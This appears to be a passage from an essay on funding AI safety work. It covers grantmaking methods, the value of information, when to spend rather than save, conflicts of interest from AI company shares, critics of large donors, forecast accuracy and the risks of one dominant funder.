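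This method can find good projects that a committee would reject, but it also gives money to whoever is most overoptimistic. If 11 recommenders think a project is harmful and one loves it, the project may still get a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) marks grants that recommenders publicly oppose, including one of $119,000 to the Charter Cities Institute that two of them opposed. Recommenders also have little time. Mowshowitz, who has served three times, worked well beyond the required hours and still had to rely on rules of thumb.

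EA Funds makes much smaller grants. Its Long-Term Future Fund has made over 820, worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each on average. A long investigation makes little sense for a grant of that size, and an applicant who has to wait may take a more secure job. EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens. It accepts applications from anyone to its new Transformative AI Fund because they might include projects that no funder had thought to request. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, closed an open call for AI governance proposals so that its staff could spend more time creating projects they consider important.

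The three methods work best together. A small grant can fund a founder until there is something to investigate, and temporary recommenders can support a project that specialists have overlooked. But the same people often advise several funders, so three approvals may not be independent.

### When information is worth more than direct work

A funder can also pay for research that does not itself reduce risk but helps the funder choose better grants. The value of information is the expected improvement in the funder's decisions. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) calculates this for perfect information, which removes all uncertainty. No real study does that, so the result is an upper limit on what a study is worth.

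In the example from the discussion of decision rules, the last $10 million could go to an AI grant that saves 24,000, 3,000, 240 or 30 lives in four equally likely cases, or to a malaria grant that saves 2,000 lives in all four.

- Without research, the funder chooses AI and saves about 6,800 lives on average.
- With perfect information, it chooses AI in the two good cases and malaria in the other two, and saves 7,750 on average.

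The funder could spend up to 12% of its money, or $1.2 million, on perfect information and still save as many lives as before. A $500,000 study that settled the question would therefore be a better use of that money than direct work. Even with only a 50% chance of settling it, the study would be slightly better.

A study that showed whether the AI grant works as estimated would be worth as much as perfect information, because the funder would then always make the right choice. A study that showed only whether the risk is 3% or 0.38% would save about 240 more lives on average, roughly a quarter of the gain from perfect information. On these numbers, a funder should pay for evidence about what grants achieve before paying for another survey about the probability of extinction.

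The value of research also depends on how much money it could guide. If the same study could guide $1 billion of similar grants, perfect information would be worth up to $120 million. Large funders therefore have much more reason to pay for research than small ones, and publishing the results lets small donors benefit too. Research has no such value when every plausible result would lead to the same grant, or when the results arrive after the money has been spent.

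Barrett's example compares tracking and deflecting asteroids with storing food for everyone on Earth. If nuclear war is among the dangers, stored food looks more cost-effective on average, but there is a 20% chance that deflection is better. Perfect information is then worth $2 billion. If the comparison covers only asteroids and comets, deflection is almost certainly better, and perfect information is worth $400 million.

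### Spending now or saving

Money that a funder invests can pay for more work later, but it is useless for AI safety if dangerous AI arrives first. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models the choice between spending now and investing for a single funder that controls all the money set aside for AI risk. In the model, spending builds up safety research and influence over AI developers, and each extra dollar spent in a year buys less of both.

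Cook and Corlouer found that the best rate of spending varied widely with the assumptions. If safety was hard to achieve and the median date for AGI was 2030, the best rate was about 35% of the funder's capital each year until 2030. If the median date was 2050 instead, it was about 5% or 6%. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were then spending at most 3%, and found that higher spending did well across a wide range of simulated worlds.

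The model can't give a funder an exact spending rate, because its inputs are guesses and it represents research by outsiders poorly. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes an older model that never recommends spending more than 5% a year, even if AGI is expected soon, but says the model is not correct. Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 equals about a tenth of what Good Ventures held in late 2025. That is fast by most foundations' standards, but reasonable if powerful AI may be only a few years away.

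The money expected from AI company shares strengthens the case for spending now. Suppose a funder saves $10 million for three years and it grows to $13.3 million. If the field's total spending has risen fivefold by then, each dollar might do only a fifth as much good, so the savings would achieve what $2.7 million achieves today. If the new money never comes, saving is better. On these numbers, the funder should spend now if it thinks the new money is more than 31% likely to arrive. A 20% chance of dangerous AI arriving within the three years would lower that threshold to about 8%.

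Coefficient Giving has already acted on similar reasoning in global health. According to EA Funds, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, largely because it expects more giving later, and described the increase as a one-off. EA Funds wants a similar increase in AI funding.

How quickly the new money will come is far from certain. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a conversation from July 2026, Alexander Berger puts the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion. He thinks they might spend 10% a year, or $40 billion. The political theorist Rob Reich replies that wealthy people have tended to give away only 1% to 1.5% a year, which would be $4 billion to $6 billion. Reich fears that much of the money will sit in donor-advised funds, which give donors an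 immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for making grants. Berger's impression is that these funds pay out around 20% a year on average, although Reich points out that the average can include accounts that pay out nothing. Two philanthropy advisers writing in Fortune (2026) find the results of the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to donate most of their wealth, underwhelming so far.

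A funder that wants to spend quickly may not find enough organisations able to use the money well. At Coefficient Giving, hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. The best response to this shortage is to pay early for what takes longest to build, such as new organisations and people who can assess grants, rather than give existing groups far more than they can manage.

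A crash in AI shares would shrink the new money, perhaps suddenly, since Berger's estimate depends on two potentially volatile companies. It might also be a sign that AI progress had slowed, which would make the work less urgent. If progress sped up instead, the shares would probably rise just when funders most needed the money. This is a reason to keep some AI shares despite the conflict of interest, but keeping them does not protect a grantee that has hired staff because it was promised a grant if the shares then crash. In October 2022 Cook and Corlouer named the FTX Foundation among the field's crucial funders, and the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt the next month. A funder can protect its grantees by selling enough AI shares to cover every grant it has already promised.

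## Checking the funder's own judgement

A foundation can start from a sound argument about AI risk and still make poor grants. Voters can remove a government and customers can leave a company, but a foundation that obeys the law answers to almost nobody. A Stanford Social Innovation Review profile of Open Philanthropy from about 2018 described foundations as among the least accountable of the powerful institutions in the United States. This lack of accountability lets foundations back unpopular causes, but it can also make them insular, so a foundation's board has to arrange its own checks.

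### Evidence the funder has paid for

Much of the evidence for AI grants comes from people whom Open Philanthropy employed or funded. Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith wrote their reports at Open Philanthropy. The foundation paid for the superforecasters' reviews of Carlsmith's report and the study that brought forecasters worried about AI together with sceptics. It has also funded forecasting research since 2015, including work by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered ways to select and train good forecasters.

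Funding did not always produce agreement. The superforecasters put the risk at 1%, a fifth of Carlsmith's estimate. A funder is more likely to skew expert opinion through its choice of whom to keep funding. Suppose a funder that thinks the risk is high supports 20 researchers, half of whom share its worry. In each round, it renews 90% of the worried researchers' grants but only 60% of the sceptics'. After three rounds, about seven worried researchers and two sceptics remain. In a survey of the field, more than three-quarters of the experts would then share the funder's view, although nobody had lied or changed their mind.

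A board can check for this problem by going through a proposal, crossing out every source the foundation paid for, and judging how strong the remaining case is. For AI grants, this would remove much of the forecasting but leave OpenAI's disclosures about its own agents.

### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that one outlook, which they call the techno-utopian approach, dominates research on existential risk and appeals to its key funders. Proponents of this approach believe that a highly advanced future could contain enormous value and that morality is about maximising total wellbeing. They conclude that people today have an overwhelming duty to protect that future.

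One influential definition of existential catastrophe includes a future in which humanity lives fairly and sustainably for a billion years but makes no major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also think this view narrows the choice of remedies, because people who regard giving up advanced technology as a catastrophe will prefer making AI safe to stopping it.

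Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the ethics of the far future. They also want the field to recruit people with different beliefs and put its policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens. Assemblies are a good way to find out which risks people will accept, but they are poorly suited to judging whether a training method produces deceptive AI. Their criticism is also weaker against a funder that counts only benefits to people alive today, since the example grant can still do better than malaria nets if the risk is 3%.

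Both critics worked at institutes with ties to these donors. Cremer has said that some senior scholars tried to stop the paper because they feared for their funding, and that she does not know whether the fear was justified. The same worry came up later in *lukeprog's quick takes*, in an exchange with lukeprog, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance. A commenter agreed that the foundation was happy to work with its critics, but guessed that criticising Moskovitz or Good Ventures would make a grant less likely. Lukeprog gave examples of staff and grantees who had publicly criticised AI companies, but these are only weak reassurance because the commenter was worried about criticism of the donor.

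Open Philanthropy has paid for criticism of its views on AI. It published reviews of Carlsmith's report, including one in which Thorstad put the risk at one in five million, and in 2023 it ran an essay contest that gave prizes to several sceptical entries. This is good evidence that it will listen to people who think the risk is low. But the foundation chose the questions and the judges, and neither exercise addressed Cremer and Kemp's complaint about who gets to decide. It would be a stricter test if the foundation announced beforehand which result would change its budget.

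### Personal and financial ties

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains its $30 million grant to OpenAI and discloses Karnofsky's personal ties to OpenAI researchers. Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI one of the two most important companies to work with, and it based that judgement largely on the views of its technical advisers. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Dario's sister, Daniela.

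The judgement was right, since OpenAI became one of the leading AI companies. The disclosure also let readers see the conflict, but they could not learn from it whether people without these ties would have made the same grant. By Hoffman's count in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. A board can deal with such a conflict by asking advisers with no stake in the outcome to assess the grant and keeping everyone with close ties out of the decision.

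People also move between funders and companies. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025), and later joined Anthropic. Carlsmith explained his own move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. One commenter on that post argued that even honourable people who own shares tend to rationalise when nobody can tell whether a particular decision is dangerous. Most decisions about AI risk involve that uncertainty.

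Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. In early 2025 he and Cari Tuna moved the shares into a non-profit vehicle, so that any large return would go to philanthropy. Tuna told Forbes India that they also wanted to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest, and that neither they nor their foundation owned a stake in OpenAI. The Anthropic shares were worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025. A year later The New York Times expected them to be worth billions (quoted in Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). Moskovitz, who has been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, worries that AI is advancing too fast for society to control.

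After the transfer, the couple no longer profit personally when Anthropic's shares rise, but their philanthropy still has more to spend. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, a fifth of it in AI shares, and is considering funding a campaign for a law that would halve the shares' price. If the campaign succeeds, the foundation loses $1 billion, enough for a hundred grants of $10 million. That prospect could lead even staff with no interest in personal gain to look for reasons against the law. Selling the shares would remove this conflict of interest, but also the foundation's hedge against faster AI progress. A foundation that keeps them should ask outsiders to assess any grant that could affect their price.

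In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) sees a wider form of this dependence, in which independent scrutiny of AI companies relies on those companies' valuations. Stan's example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face hack and has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Most of Coefficient Giving's money still comes from a Facebook fortune, so the concern applies more to future grants than to this one. The concern already applies to the OpenAI Foundation. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that some philanthropic leaders question the foundation's independence, although two state attorneys general approved its structure.

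### Grants that may do harm

Nobody has measured whether the 2017 grant sped up OpenAI. One commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* compares OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. On those assumptions, if OpenAI had $100 million from other sources, it would have had a 63% chance of at least one breakthrough, and the $30 million grant would have raised that to 73%. If it had $1 billion, a breakthrough would have been almost certain without the grant. OpenAI's original funders had promised up to $1 billion, but that doesn't establish how much money it had.

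Another commenter, who had discussed the grant with Karnofsky, thought that OpenAI would certainly have started without it, and that less money in 2017 would probably have led OpenAI to raise funds and create its for-profit arm sooner. The commenter admitted that it is hard to establish what difference one board member makes, so the grant's main intended benefit is as uncertain as the harm. Hoffman objected that the grant lent OpenAI credibility as a safety project, which it could have done even if OpenAI did not need the $30 million.

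Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, and whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk. These are good questions, but Open Philanthropy tied the in-depth review to a decision about renewing the grant. A board should require a review of every large grant that could do harm, whether or not anyone wants to renew it, and ask a critic of the grant to help write the review.

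Political grants can also provoke a backlash. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes a draft law by two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, that would have written the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law but overridden many other state laws. A leading safety group ran advertisements against Trahan that linked the override to school shootings and ignored the safety measures. Leicht, who liked the draft, fears that politicians with new ideas about AI safety will now keep quiet. He accepts that any one group has to choose a strategy, but he worries that donors have few other groups to choose from, so a large amount of new money would go into the same strategy.

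A large funder can crowd out other approaches without meaning to. Before Open Philanthropy began funding farm animal welfare, the whole movement spent no more than $25 million a year. The foundation then gave $47 million over a few years, which steered activists towards better conditions for chickens and fish and away from vegan advocacy and animal sanctuaries. In AI policy, lukeprog confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy. He added that other donors had millions of dollars available for such work, and that good proposals were scarcer than money. Critics replied that people may not develop proposals they expect the largest donor to refuse. A funder can reduce this problem by publishing what it will not support, so other donors know where the gaps are.

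### The charge that donors manufacture fear

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, blames donors for Americans' distrust of the technology. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks bases this on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors connected with effective altruism, puts the total at more than $1 billion, and names Open Philanthropy as by far the largest source. Sacks calls it "propaganda money" and cites polls in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

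The funding records are good evidence that a few donors support much of the field, which the funders' own figures confirm, but weak evidence of a coordinated campaign. The hundreds of recipients include university laboratories and blogs, and the $1 billion pays for research as well as publicity. The polls add little evidence, since China and the United States differ in far more than their philanthropy. A better test would track American opinion on each issue before and after the campaigns.

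Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replies that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the dangers that concern the billionaires. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with news headlines give each side some support, suggesting that donors could have increased the fear of catastrophe without causing most of the public's distrust.

Open Philanthropy answered that it supports nonpartisan work, expects AI to bring great benefits, and sees unprecedented risks that leaders across the political spectrum also recognise. It could answer the charge more directly by publishing how much it spends on persuasion and how much on research.

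Sacks has also accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to win regulation that suits it, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Safety groups will find this charge harder to rebut if Anthropic's shares become one of their main sources of money. That funding would be a reason to want their arguments confirmed by people who don't depend on it, though it wouldn't make the arguments wrong.

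### What the funder's forecasts measure

Open Philanthropy's staff attach forecasts to many grants, such as a 70% chance that a grantee will have staff in at least two more countries by a certain date. Prieto (2022) analysed the results in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*. By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 forecasts and marked 743 of them true or false.

Prieto used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The staff scored 0.217, close to the 0.21 that untrained volunteers achieved in the first year of a well-known forecasting project, although the questions were different.

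The staff's confidence was mostly about right, except when they were more than 90% sure. They were correct on only slightly more than half of those forecasts, though there were just eight of them. They were worse at telling likely successes from likely failures, perhaps because they spent only seconds or minutes on most forecasts.

The investigators usually scored their own forecasts, and about 45% of those that had come due had no true-or-false score. A board could fix both problems by having an outsider score a random sample. GiveWell has had similar difficulties. It made 660 forecasts between 2021 and 2023, checked the 198 that had results, and concluded that it had a lot of work to do.

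Even perfect scores would leave the main question open, because most of these forecasts concern a grantee's milestones rather than the risk itself.

Retrospective reviews can be more thorough. After animal rights activists argued that cage-free housing might not improve hens' lives, Cotra spent the equivalent of six weeks reviewing the evidence. She concluded that Open Philanthropy's grants had probably helped hens on balance, but that it had been a mistake not to review the research more thoroughly earlier. The foundation deserves credit for publishing this, although the review came after the grants and after outsiders had complained. An AI review would be harder because researchers cannot observe how AI would have developed otherwise, whereas they can compare hens in two kinds of housing.

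### Counting the hits

Hits-based giving needs a few successes large enough to make up for many failures. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Hurford proposed testing whether foundations achieve this. A researcher would list the greatest successes of the ten largest foundations from 1975 to 2000, then divide the benefits of those successes by everything the foundations had spent.

Including failed grants can greatly change a funder's estimated cost per life saved. Suppose a foundation makes ten grants of $10 million, and one of them saves 25,000 lives while the rest achieve nothing. The successful grant costs $400 per life saved, but the whole programme costs $4,000 per life saved, about the same as GiveWell's top charities.

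Hurford offered to pay for the study and found a volunteer. A later version of the plan would have hidden the foundations' names from the judges so that reputation could not influence them. In August 2017 Hurford reported that the project was not feasible because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the existing records usually began after 2000.

Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants, so outsiders could attempt a similar study of its AI programme. They could count the safety methods that developers adopted, since prevented catastrophes can't be counted, and ask independent judges how many of those methods would have appeared without the grants. They should include failed projects and, if the foundation shares its files, a sample of rejected proposals that were funded elsewhere. If the rejected projects did just as well, the foundation's staff would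 have little reason to trust their own selection.

### One large funder or several

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and that the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, gave $60 million. Coefficient Giving's share was nearly three-quarters of the money listed. The 2026 estimates are $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which would reduce Coefficient Giving's share to about 56%. The figures are rough and may count some money twice.

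When one funder is this large, a single grantmaker's mistake can close an organisation, and a scandal at the funder could damage the whole field. Several large funders could correct one another. If each had a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, and they judged independently, the chance that five funders would all reject it is about 0.2%.

Having more funders also makes a harmful project more likely to be funded. If each funder has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one funds it rises from 5% with one funder to 23% with five. Funders can limit this danger by telling one another about serious objections before they decide. For AI, where a grant can raise the risk, a handful of large funders that share warnings but make their own decisions looks better than one funder or fifty.

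Both calculations assume independent judgement, so a donor who wants to add a real check should look for staff and advisers outside the existing funders' circle, even if these recruits make more mistakes at first.

### A checklist for a board

A board could ask these questions every year:

- How strong is the case for the programme without the research and forecasts that the foundation paid for?
- Which staff, advisers or donors have shares in an AI company or close ties to one, and did they take part in decisions that affect it?
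- Which grants could have made AI more dangerous, and what does a well-informed critic think of them?
- Has an outsider scored a random sample of old forecasts, including some for grants that the foundation did not renew?
- Which grantees would close if the foundation left, and can they criticise it safely?
- What finding would make the board cut the programme?

The board should answer the last question with a number before it sees the year's results. Suppose the AI programme spends $100 million a year and only people alive today count. To match malaria grants, it has to remove at least one part in 12,000 of a 3% risk each year, or about one part in 1,500 of a 0.38% risk. The board could agree to halve the budget if independent reviewers find no credible case that the programme achieves this. It could also agree to stop any type of grant that the reviewers think is as likely to raise the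 risk as to lower it.
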